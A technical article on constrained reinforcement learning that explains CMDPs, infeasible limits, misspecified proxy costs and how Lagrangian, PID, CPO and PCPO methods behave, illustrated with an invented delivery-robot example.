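# Infeasible constraints and misspecified costs in constrained reinforcement learning

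## Constrained decision problems and the two ways their constraints fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent's actions also incur costs, such as collisions, lateness or energy use, and the designer sets a limit on each. The agent must find the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping every cost within its limit. Researchers have applied this approach to robots, power grids, finance and self-driving cars.

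Constraints can fail in two ways. They can be infeasible, meaning that no behaviour satisfies all of them at once. The cost can also be misspecified. The agent trains on a stand-in for the harm that the designer had in mind, so it can satisfy every constraint as written while that harm still occurs. The two failures call for different remedies, and a misspecified cost can hide infeasibility.

### The model and a small example

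The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman treated at book length in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, add cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ, which assign numbers to what the agent does in each state, and thresholds d₁, …, dₘ. The expected discounted total of cost i under policy π is

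Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With J(π) for the corresponding total of the reward, the problem is to

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

A policy that meets every threshold is feasible. Many authors write the constraints as utilities that must stay above a floor, which changes only the signs. Each threshold applies to an average over runs, so a feasible policy may exceed it on many runs.

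The following example is an invention for this text and comes from no experiment. A delivery robot makes one choice per episode, between two routes:

| | Reward | Harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Route B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Threshold | none | 2 | 2 |

If the robot takes route A with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p, its expected harm is 1 + 3p and its expected delay is 4 − 3p. It meets the harm limit when p is at most 1/3 and the delay limit when p is at least 2/3. Expected harm and delay always sum to 5, but the two limits sum to only 4, so the robot can meet either limit alone but not both.

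### Why designers limit a cost instead of weighting it

Instead of limiting the cost, one can multiply it by a weight, subtract it from the reward, and have the agent maximise the difference, but the weight is hard to choose. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that a weight has no straightforward relation to the total cost of the resulting policy, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. Achiam and colleagues had this difficulty with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a weight of 1 on the cost, the robot pursued reward and accumulated massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward.

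Better tuning would presumably have helped there, but in some problems it cannot. When the harm limit is the only constraint, the delivery robot's best feasible policy is p = 1/3, with a reward of 6. If we replace the limit with a weight w on harm, route A is worth 10 − 4w and route B is worth 4 − w, so the robot always takes A if w is below 2 and always takes B if w is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture is worth the same, so no weight makes p = 1/3 the only best policy.

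*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example, in which an agent monitors two regions. From its base it must move to one of the regions, and from either region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at base. Tossing a fair coin at every step achieves this exactly. Now suppose the designer rewards time at base with 1 and replaces the two requirements with bonuses for time in the regions. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at base, which leaves less than the two-thirds that the regions need between them. If a bonus exceeds 1, the agent stays permanently in the region with the larger bonus. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same. The general reason is that an unconstrained problem always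 has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas the solution of a constrained problem often has to randomise.

This is consistent with another result of Paternain and colleagues, that the weighted and constrained problems give the same frontier of trade-offs between reward and cost. At the right weights, the best feasible policy maximises the weighted reward, but many other policies may also maximise it, and the weighted reward doesn't distinguish the best feasible policy from the others.

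### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Expected reward and cost depend on the policy in a complicated, non-convex way. They become simple after a change of variable. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each pair of state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to 1. The expected total of any cost is then the sum of C(s, a) μ(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and this is linear in μ. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out which frequencies are possible. They must be non-negative, and for every state s they must satisfy

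Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). In words, the time that the agent spends in a state has to match the rate at which it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Any μ that passes this test belongs to a policy, and dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers that policy's action probabilities.

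A finite CMDP with known dynamics is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software can solve it, though slowly. Grontas and colleagues report that a commercial solver took over twelve minutes on a problem with 5,000 states, 10 actions and dense transitions. A learning agent, however, usually does not know the transition probabilities.

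The linear program also gives infeasibility a geometric meaning. The frequencies that some policy can produce form one convex set, and the frequencies that satisfy the thresholds form another. The constraints are infeasible exactly when these sets do not intersect, in which case a flat boundary called a separating hyperplane fits between them. In the delivery example, let x and y be the frequencies of routes A and B. Every policy has x + y = 1. The limits require 4x + y ≤ 2 and x + 4y ≤ 2, and adding these gives x + y ≤ 0.8. The line x + y = 0.9 therefore separates the two sets.

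It is hard to tell whether a threshold is feasible just by looking at it. Grontas and colleagues simulated an agent that crosses a grid of 625 cells, 45 of them obstacles, with a 5 percent chance at each move of ending up in a random neighbouring cell. They limited both the discounted time the agent takes to arrive and the discounted probability of collision. With the time limit at 0.9, a collision limit of 0.0002 was feasible and a limit of 0.00002 was not.

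### The Lagrangian and strict feasibility

Most learning algorithms for large problems work with a weighted reward after all, but they adjust the weights as they go. They start from the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ),

in which each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. The algorithm raises a multiplier while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it while the policy meets the constraint with slack. For fixed multipliers, the largest value of L over all policies is an upper bound on the best feasible reward. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this bound as small as possible.

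For the delivery robot with the harm limit alone, the bound is 10 − 2λ for λ up to 2 and 4 + λ for larger λ. Its minimum is 6, at λ = 2, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that these two values are always equal (strong duality) if rewards are bounded and the problem is strictly feasible. Their proof relies on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures.

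Strict feasibility, or the Slater condition, means that some policy meets every threshold with room to spare. If that room is ξ, then the optimal multiplier for a single constraint cannot be large. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show that

λ* ≤ (best feasible reward − reward of the policy with room) / ξ.

In the example, always taking route B gives a reward of 4 and a harm of 1, which leaves room of 1. The bound is (6 − 4)/1 = 2, which equals the multiplier.

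The ceiling on the multiplier is arguably the more important of the two benefits. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality in its setting without the Slater condition, but still uses the condition to bound the multiplier. The delivery robot shows how the two can come apart. Lower the harm threshold to 1, so that only p = 0 is feasible and there is no room at all. The upper bound on reward is now 10 − 3λ until λ reaches 2, and 4 for every larger λ. Its minimum is still correct, but every multiplier from 2 upwards attains it. An algorithm has no ceiling to aim under. (If no policy is feasible, matters are worse, since the multipliers can then grow without end.)

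Most convergence proofs assume strict feasibility. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) and *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) both describe the assumption as standard, and *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) imposes it to keep the range of multipliers bounded. Ding and colleagues call it mild because designers usually know of a strictly feasible policy. That seems fair for a single constraint, since a robot can avoid harming anyone by staying in the depot. It is less convincing when several constraints conflict. The delivery robot has one policy that stays well within the harm limit and another that stays well within the delay limit, but no policy that satisfies both.

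One exception is *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025), which bounds both the constraint violation and the regret of an agent that learns over T episodes. Regret is the reward the agent forgoes compared with the best feasible policy. The best earlier guarantee for this setting grew as √T/ρ², where ρ measures the available room, or else as the faster-growing T^(3/4). The new bound grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, even with no room at all, provided that the costs come from a fixed distribution. But regret is still measured against the best feasible policy, so at least one feasible policy has to exist. The result therefore covers the robot with a harm threshold of 1 but not the robot with both limits at 2.

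### What "infeasible" can mean

Authors use "infeasible" for several situations that are easy to confuse. In the simplest, no policy meets all the thresholds, as in the delivery example. More training cannot help, so someone has to change the limits or accept a violation.

Often, though, the current policy violates the limits but another would meet them. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the two cases. A state is infeasible if no policy solves the constrained problem from there, and a policy is infeasible in a state if that policy does not solve it. In the paper's simulation of emergency braking, a policy trained for 50 steps drove the car into states that the constraint rules out. After 10,000 steps under the same constraint, the policy kept the car out of them.

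An algorithm can also be unable to reach the feasible set in one update. Many algorithms change the policy only slightly each time because their estimates of reward and cost are accurate only near the current policy. The region where an algorithm relies on these estimates, called the trust region, may contain no feasible policy. Suppose the delivery robot faces only the harm limit, takes route A with probability 0.9, and can change that probability by at most 0.1 per update. A feasible policy takes route A with probability at most 1/3, but the next update can lower the probability only to 0.8. Achiam and colleagues found that approximation errors can put their own algorithm in this position, and they added a separate kind of update to handle it.

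Violation is unavoidable from some states, as when a car is too close to an obstacle and moving too fast to brake in time. Such states can occur in a feasible CMDP because the limits apply to averages, so a policy can meet them despite a few bad runs. Yang and colleagues require the constraint to hold at every step, which means a policy must never enter such a state.

Lastly, the set of policies that the designer allows may be too small. If both thresholds in the delivery example are raised to 2.5, the only policy that meets both limits is to take each route half the time, and it meets them exactly. For a robot whose software cannot randomise, p is either 0 or 1 and the problem remains infeasible. The same can happen with a neural network, which cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can approximate every policy closely and still cannot meet the limits,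 then no policy could have met them by more than a small margin. The size of that margin depends on the approximation error and grows as the discount factor approaches 1. In their grid-world experiment, an agent with a very coarse representation of its surroundings could not learn a successful policy. A small policy class also weakens the theory of multipliers. According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the usual route to strong duality combines the Slater condition with a policy class that covers all Markovian policies, which are those that act on the current state alone.

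### When the limits hold and the harm happens anyway

The discussion so far assumes that the cost function is correct. The true harm is what the designer wants to limit, and the proxy cost is what the agent trains on. The proxy is misspecified if it differs from the true harm on behaviour that the agent can reach, since errors in situations that never arise do no damage.

Suppose the delivery robot's harm sensor misses most of the harm on route A and records 1 instead of 4. Recorded harm is then 1 whichever route the robot takes. Always taking route A now appears to satisfy both limits, with a delay of 1, and earns the full reward of 10. But the true harm is 4, twice the threshold. The faulty sensor has also made an infeasible problem look feasible. No test for infeasibility will detect this, because any such test uses only the recorded costs.

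Yang and colleagues give a rule that would prevent the problem if designers could always apply it. They distinguish the task's real constraint, such as avoiding collisions, from the constraint the designer writes into the training problem. The written constraint may differ from the real one, but any state that satisfies it must also satisfy the real one at the current step. The robot's sensor breaks this rule. Checking the rule requires a formula for the real constraint, which a designer who resorts to a proxy often lacks. Grontas and colleagues require less knowledge of the true cost, which is unknown and which the stated cost only approximates. They assume that it lies in a known set, so the designer can limit the worst case over that set.

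Designers can also make a proxy differ from its target on purpose. Achiam and colleagues trained most of their agents on an enlarged cost, which adds to the original cost an estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. They then checked the agents against the original cost, which they call the "true" constraint, and found that training on the enlarged cost generally improved compliance. But the original cost is also a designer's formula, which assigns one point for being in an unsafe state, so compliance with it is evidence about harm only to the extent that the designer defined the unsafe states correctly.

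Unintended errors can also overstate harm. If the robot's sensor reads 3 on route B and 4 on route A, recorded harm exceeds the limit of 2 whatever the robot does. The limit then looks impossible to meet, although the robot could actually meet it by taking route A at most a third of the time.

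## What multiplier-based learners do when no policy meets the limits

Algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers do not check whether a feasible policy exists. They alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers, and they continue even when the limits conflict. The resulting behaviour depends on settings that a designer may not have regarded as safety decisions, such as the step size, which of the many policies the algorithm returns, and whether the code caps the multipliers.

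### One round of the primal-dual method

The standard procedure is the primal-dual method, which works by turns on the policy (the primal variable) and the multipliers (the dual variables). In the first half of a round the multipliers stay fixed, and the policy improves on the reward minus the weighted costs,

r(s, a) − Σᵢ λᵢ Cᵢ(s, a).

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm will serve. In the second half, the algorithm estimates each expected cost and moves each multiplier by a step size η times the violation:

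λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ)).

Taking the maximum with zero stops a multiplier from going negative, which would pay the agent for incurring cost.

Versions of the method differ in how much the policy improves before each multiplier update. In the version that Paternain and colleagues analysed, the policy trains almost to its optimum in every round. This takes a lot of computation, so many algorithms, including the one in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), make one small policy update per round and change the multipliers on a slower schedule. Paternain and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small experiment in 2019. Their agent could reach its goal over either of two bridges and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99 percent probability. When every round used the exact best path, the gap between the dual bound and the best feasible reward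 effectively vanished. With one policy update per round, the gap closed more slowly, but the agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

Even in a feasible problem, the policies may oscillate around the solution without converging to it. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore prove convergence for an average over all the rounds and point out that the method can fail to converge without averaging. The average must be taken over the occupancy measures rather than the action probabilities, because expected costs are linear only in the occupancy measures. A simple way to do this is to store every policy, draw one at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end.

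### Why the multipliers stay finite or grow without end

Suppose some policy π̄ meets every limit with room of at least ξ. Let D(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. It cannot be smaller than the value for π̄, so

D(λ) ≥ J(π̄) + ξ Σᵢ λᵢ.

At the optimal multipliers, strong duality makes the left side equal to the best feasible reward J*. Rearranging gives

Σᵢ λᵢ* ≤ (J* − J(π̄)) / ξ.

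Ding and colleagues give this bound for one constraint. Chen and colleagues give a version for several constraints, in which ξ is the smallest room that π̄ leaves and any known upper bound on the reward can replace J*. For example, if both of the delivery robot's limits are raised to 2.6, taking each route half the time leaves room of 0.1 and earns 7. No policy earns more than 10, so the optimal multipliers sum to at most (10 − 7)/0.1 = 30. With limits of 2.51, the same calculation gives 300. The true sum is 2 in both cases, so the bound is looser when the room is smaller.

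The argument requires a single policy that stays strictly below every limit, and *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) still assumes one exists when it analyzes several agents under shared constraints.

When the constraints are infeasible, the hyperplane that separates the achievable costs from the permitted ones supplies non-negative weights wᵢ such that, for some ε > 0, every policy has

Σᵢ wᵢ (Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ) ≥ ε.

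For the delivery robot with both limits at 2, the weights are both 1. Harm and delay sum to 5 and the limits sum to 4, so ε is 1. Adding t times these weights to the multipliers lowers the Lagrangian by at least tε for every policy, so no finite multipliers minimize D(λ). Paternain and colleagues note in passing, when they discuss neural-network policies, that an infeasible problem has a multiplier of infinite norm. Their upper bound on the number of rounds to convergence grows with the squared distance from the starting multipliers to the optimal ones, so it gives no guarantee here.

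We can calculate how fast the multipliers diverge. *On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs* (2015) shows that, under the update above, a multiplier after T rounds is at least its starting value plus η times the sum of all the violations so far. This holds because the update's only correction, resetting negative values to zero, raises the multiplier. Weighting these inequalities by wᵢ and adding them shows that the weighted sum of the multipliers is at least ηεT, whatever policies the learner tried. *Ergodic, primal convergence in dual subgradient schemes for convex programming, II* (2017) describes the same divergence for convex optimisation in general.

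The inequality also explains why the method works when a feasible policy exists. If the multiplier λᵢ starts at zero, the average violation over T rounds is at most λᵢ(T)/(ηT), which shrinks to zero as T grows if the multiplier stays bounded.

### The delivery robot under both limits

Both limits are now 2 again, both multipliers start at zero, and the step size is 0.1. Without the constants, route A is worth 10 − 4λ_harm − λ_delay and route B is worth 4 − λ_harm − 4λ_delay. The robot prefers A when λ_harm − λ_delay is less than 2 and B when it is greater. If the robot always takes the route it prefers, and takes A in a tie, the run goes as follows.

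| Round | Route taken | λ_harm afterwards | λ_delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | A | 2.0 | 0 |
| 11 | A | 2.2 | 0 |
| 12 | B | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 13 | A | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 14 | B | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 1,011 | A | 52.2 | 50.0 |

Route A exceeds the harm limit by 2 and is 1 below the delay limit, while Route B exceeds the delay limit by 2 and is 1 below the harm limit. Once both multipliers are positive, their sum therefore rises by 0.1 every round, whichever route or mixture of routes the robot takes. From round 11 on, the robot alternates between A and B. The time average of its choices approaches p = 1/2, with a harm of 2.5, a delay of 2.5 and a reward of 7.

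No single policy from the run is that mixture. A designer who deploys the latest policy gets a robot that always takes A, with a harm of 4, or one that always takes B, with a delay of 4, depending on whether the run stopped after an odd or an even round. To get the compromise, the designer has to store the policies and mix them.

The average p is one half because the gap between the multipliers stays close to 2. For the gap to stay there, both multipliers must rise at the same rate, and with equal step sizes this requires equal average violations. Doubling the step size for harm moves the average to p = 4/9, with a harm of 2.33 and a delay of 2.67. Expressing harm in different units would also move it. With equal step sizes the result is at least a recognisable compromise, since p = 1/2 has the smallest sum of squared violations of any policy. *Ergodic, primal convergence* confirms for convex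 problems that the solutions found along the way remain informative when the constraints are inconsistent.

### Capped multipliers

Many proofs and programs cap the multipliers. Ding and colleagues keep theirs between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ), which is twice the largest possible optimal multiplier when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues need a cap to bound the weighted costs and therefore the size of each update. Tessler and colleagues also cap the multiplier, but they allow an infinite cap if every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible, which rules out infeasible problems. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent keeps its own multiplier under a fixed cap, and the agents choose their actions using the average of these multipliers.

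If both of the delivery robot's multipliers have a ceiling of 5, the harm multiplier reaches it first, in round 67, because it leads by about 2. It then can't rise to offset further harm. The delay multiplier keeps climbing until it is close to 3, and it can stay near there only if delay violations average zero. The robot settles into a cycle of one B and two As, which averages p = 2/3, with a harm of 3, a delay of 2 and a reward of 8. The violation now falls entirely on harm, instead of being split equally between harm and delay as it was without a ceiling.

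The general reason is that a cap turns a constraint into a fixed linear penalty. If each multiplier can be at most Λ, then for any given policy the lowest value of the Lagrangian is

J(π) − Λ Σᵢ max(0, Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ),

and the learner is in effect maximising this quantity. In a feasible problem that does no harm, provided Λ is larger than the optimal multipliers. Ding and colleagues show why. The optimal multiplier limits how much reward an agent can gain per unit of violation, so a steeper penalty makes every violation a net loss. In an infeasible problem some violation is unavoidable and the penalty only influences where it falls. For the delivery robot, total violation is exactly 1 at every p between 1/3 and 2/3. The penalty is the same throughout that range, so the reward decides, and reward favours route A.

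Any common ceiling above 2 gives p = 2/3, so a designer cannot protect people from harm by raising both ceilings together. With a common ceiling below 2, the robot always takes route A. Setting different ceilings for harm and delay can change the policy. With a ceiling of 10 for harm and 5 for delay, the best policy is p = 1/3, which meets the harm limit and lets delay rise to 3.

The shape of the cap also affects which policy is best. Chen and colleagues limit the length of the whole multiplier vector (the square root of the sum of squares) instead of each multiplier separately. The corresponding penalty is proportional to the length of the violation vector, which favours spreading the violation across the constraints. With a maximum length of 10, the delivery robot's best policy is p = 11/21, with a harm of about 2.57 and a delay of about 2.43. Chen and colleagues chose this form to prove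 convergence in feasible problems, and that would be a strange basis for deciding how much harm to accept. Augmented Lagrangian methods offer a more deliberate choice. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) uses separate penalties to determine which constraints the solution meets exactly.

### Swamped rewards and oscillation

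In a real training run, the first symptom is often that the reward stops affecting the learner's choices. After round 1,011, the delivery robot's route A has a weighted value of −248.8 and route B has −248.2, and the robot chooses between them based only on this difference of 0.6. A 1 percent error in the estimated harm of route A shifts its value by about 2.1, more than three times the difference. The exact alternation in the table therefore depends on perfect estimates, and a learner that estimates costs from a few episodes would choose its route largely by chance.

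Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, met a milder form of this problem. They minimised a control cost while requiring a minimum reward, which an untrained agent could not yet earn. The multiplier could grow very large before the agent learned the task, which destabilised learning. They therefore rescaled the two terms so that their weights, λ/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ), always sum to 1, and limited how small the second weight could become, which caps λ. This keeps the terms to a manageable size but does not restore the balance between them. Under the same rescaling, the delivery robot's reward would carry a weight of about 1 percent after round 1,011. Bohez and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier for each state. They acknowledge that a fixed requirement may then be impossible in some states, for example while a pendulum is still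 swinging up, and in those states only the cap would stop the multiplier from growing.

Older experiments with fixed weights give an idea of how very large multipliers affect a policy. In 2018, Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average torque below 25 percent. With a weight of 100 on torque, the reward of a two-legged running robot fell from 2,989.5 to −2.4, and that of a swimming robot from 94.4 to 11.7, though both met the limit. A humanoid robot's reward fell from 617.1 to 119.4, and it used slightly more torque than with no penalty (30.5 percent against 28.6). So a heavy penalty can fail to reduce even the quantity it penalizes, presumably because training breaks down.

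Another symptom is oscillation, and the delivery example shows where it comes from. Take the harm limit alone, which is feasible, and let the policy change gradually at a speed α times the slope of its weighted reward. Away from the extremes,

dp/dt = α(6 − 3λ) and dλ/dt = η(3p − 1).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −9αη (p − 1/3).

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The probability p oscillates around 1/3 indefinitely, and the multiplier lags the violation by a quarter of a cycle. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) cites a similar 2020 observation by Adam Stooke and colleagues that cost and multiplier oscillate with a fixed phase and make learning unstable.

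With both limits in force, the same calculation for the gap between the multipliers gives d²p/dt² = −18αη (p − 1/2). The policy oscillates as before, but faster and around a different centre, so oscillation alone is not evidence of infeasibility. It can also arise without a badly chosen step size. According to *LOCU* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation with many constraints, the gradients of several constraints may cancel and stall the policy, or reinforce one another and destabilise the multipliers. In the delivery robot's case, raising p increases harm exactly as fast as it reduces delay, so the constraint gradients cancel when the multipliers are equal, and only the reward moves the policy.

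### PID control and the 2025 comparison

Stooke and colleagues proposed to damp the oscillation with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that reacts to an error in three ways. The multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P v + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where v is the current violation, I is the running total of violations (never below zero) and ∂ is the latest increase in cost (zero if the cost fell). The three coefficients K set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The ordinary update, which researchers also call gradient ascent, corresponds to the integral term alone.

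A proportional term adds −9αK_P dp/dt to the spring equation for the harm limit. This term acts as friction, so the swings die out and p settles at 1/3. When the limits conflict, friction can also let the delivery robot's policy settle at p = 1/2 instead of swinging around it, so the designer no longer has to store and mix old policies to get the compromise.

But PID control cannot create a feasible policy. Harm and delay still sum to 5, so the combined running total of their violations rises by at least 1 per round, and the sum of the multipliers grows by at least K_I per round on average. Setting K_I to zero would stop the growth but introduce a different error. With the harm limit alone, the robot needs a multiplier of 2 to hold p at 1/3. A purely proportional controller produces that multiplier only while harm exceeds the limit by 2/K_P, so the policy would keep violating a limit that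 it could have met.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested these updates on four simulated navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In each task, a simple robot moving on a plane must keep its cost per episode at or below 25. They first trained agents with fixed multipliers, trying 25 values per task with 10 random seeds and 10 million steps each. The best value differed between tasks, and returns fell when the multiplier was higher than necessary. Gradient ascent found policies as good as those from the best fixed multiplier on Circle1 and Goal1, and better ones on Button1 and Push1. Agents trained with gradient ascent first increased their reward while exceeding the cost limit, then brought their cost back towards it. Agents with a fixed multiplier improved more cautiously throughout training.

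The team then compared gradient ascent with a PID update over 6 seeds. For the PID update, they set the derivative coefficient to zero and the proportional and integral coefficients to 0.0001, and their settings list a maximum penalty of 100. The table gives the best return within the cost limit and the share of training steps that violated the limit after the agent first reached it.

| Task | Return: gradient ascent | Return: PID | Steps in violation: gradient ascent | Steps in violation: PID |
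|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | limit never reached | 47.3% | limit never reached |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PID multipliers moved more smoothly on all four tasks, but this led to fewer violations only on Circle1 and Push1. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control is not a plug-and-play solution and may merely shift the instability elsewhere. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on one setting of the coefficients, one kind of robot and four similar tasks. By the paper's formulas, the integral term responded to the same violations 350 times more weakly than gradient ascent, which used a step size of 0.035. This may partly explain why the PID agents failed on Goal1.

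Spoor and colleagues also suggest that violations during training may matter less than they seem, because a designer can deploy the best policy from the whole run. This works if at least one saved policy meets the limits, as happened with gradient ascent on all four tasks. When the limits conflict, no such policy exists. The delivery run produces only "always A" and "always B", and each reaches double one of the limits.

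### Telling slow learning from infeasibility

A violation at the end of training is weak evidence that no feasible policy exists. With the PID update, the cost on Goal1 stayed above the limit throughout training, as it would if the limit were infeasible, yet gradient ascent reached the limit on the same task. Tessler and colleagues reported a similar case in 2018. Their adaptive method left a two-legged walking robot at 25.2 percent torque, just above the limit of 25 percent, although the same robot used only 24.6 percent when trained with no penalty.

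The multipliers are more informative, but only after many rounds. For example, a delivery robot can meet its two limits when both are 2.51 but not when both are 2.49. In both cases the harm multiplier climbs from 0 to about 2 over about the first 14 rounds. After that, the sum of the multipliers stops growing in the feasible case and rises by 0.002 per round, or 1 every 500 rounds, in the infeasible one. Meanwhile, each multiplier jumps by about 0.15 every round as the robot changes routes. Noisy cost estimates would make the trend even harder to see.

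Theory gives no useful deadline either. Ding and colleagues prove that the average violation after T rounds is at most

(2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T).

When the room ξ is small, reducing it tenfold requires roughly a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee. A designer who does not know ξ cannot say how many rounds of persistent violation should count as proof of infeasibility.

Capping the multiplier removes much of the remaining evidence of infeasibility, because it hides the multiplier's growth. Suppose the delivery robot has only the harm limit of 2, and the code caps the multiplier at 1.5. The robot always takes route A, harm remains at 4, and the multiplier stays at its cap for the rest of the run. This limit is feasible, and with a cap of 3 the multiplier would have settled around 2. With both limits in force, the harm multiplier also stays at or near its cap, but in that case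 no cap is high enough.

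## Returning to the feasible set when one exists

When the current policy violates the limits but some other policy meets them, a multiplier method returns to the feasible set indirectly, because the multiplier has to grow before the policy changes. Other algorithms build the limit into the policy update. For the delivery robot with only the harm limit, they all bring harm back to the limit or close to it, but in different ways. When the limits conflict, they also end up with different policies.

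### The recovery step in Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, solves a small constrained problem at every update. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters θ, g the gradient of the reward, b the gradient of the cost, and c the current violation, meaning expected cost minus threshold. Close to the current policy, reward and cost are roughly linear in x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed, is roughly quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives. The update is to

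maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The last condition defines the trust region, and δ sets its size. Before solving the problem, CPO checks whether the trust region contains any point that meets the linearised limit. Write s for bᵀH⁻¹b. The largest reduction in linearised cost available inside the trust region is √(2δs), so the problem has no solution if c is greater than that. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows:

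θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − √(2δ/s) H⁻¹b.

A line search then shortens the step if necessary. Achiam and colleagues justify the step's direction by arguing that the ordinary update approaches the same direction as the overlap between the trust region and the feasible set shrinks to nothing.

For the delivery robot, the parameter is p, the probability of taking route A. Then b is 3 and H is 1/(p(1 − p)). With only the harm limit of 2 in force and p at 0.9, harm is 3.7 and the violation is 1.7. If δ is 0.01, as in the CPO experiments, one update can reduce harm by at most 0.13, so the robot takes a recovery step to p = 0.858. After nine such steps, p is 0.347. The trust region now reaches the feasible set, and the tenth step is an ordinary update to p = 1/3.

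When the small problem does have a solution, CPO computes its multipliers from scratch at each update. Achiam and colleagues saw the benefit with their four-legged circling robot. With a multiplier that adjusted gradually, the robot roughly met its cost limit until about iteration 350. It then learned to run, and the cost spiked before the multiplier had risen enough to prevent it. With CPO, the cost settled close to the limit and stayed there.

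The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the small problem, in its exact form, has a solution, then the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε measures the largest difference, in any state, between the expected cost of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's. The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the second term about 5,600 ε, while their thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 10. The bound shows that smaller updates are safer, but it would rarely certify a particular policy as safe. It also does not apply to recovery steps.

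### Projecting onto the constraint set

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that recovery steps can make slow progress. Each update of their algorithm, PCPO, first takes the best reward step inside the trust region, ignoring the cost. If the resulting policy violates the linearised cost limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies it, measured by either parameter distance or KL divergence. *CSPO* (2026), which introduces a newer algorithm, describes this as a trade-off in which the update is simpler but enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

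From p = 0.9, the reward step moves the delivery robot to p = 0.942, and the projection then moves it directly to p = 1/3. This single update does what took CPO ten updates because no trust region limits the projection. The long projection causes no problem here because harm is exactly linear in p. With a neural network policy, however, the linear estimate comes from data gathered under the old policy, and a long projection relies on that estimate far from where it was accurate.

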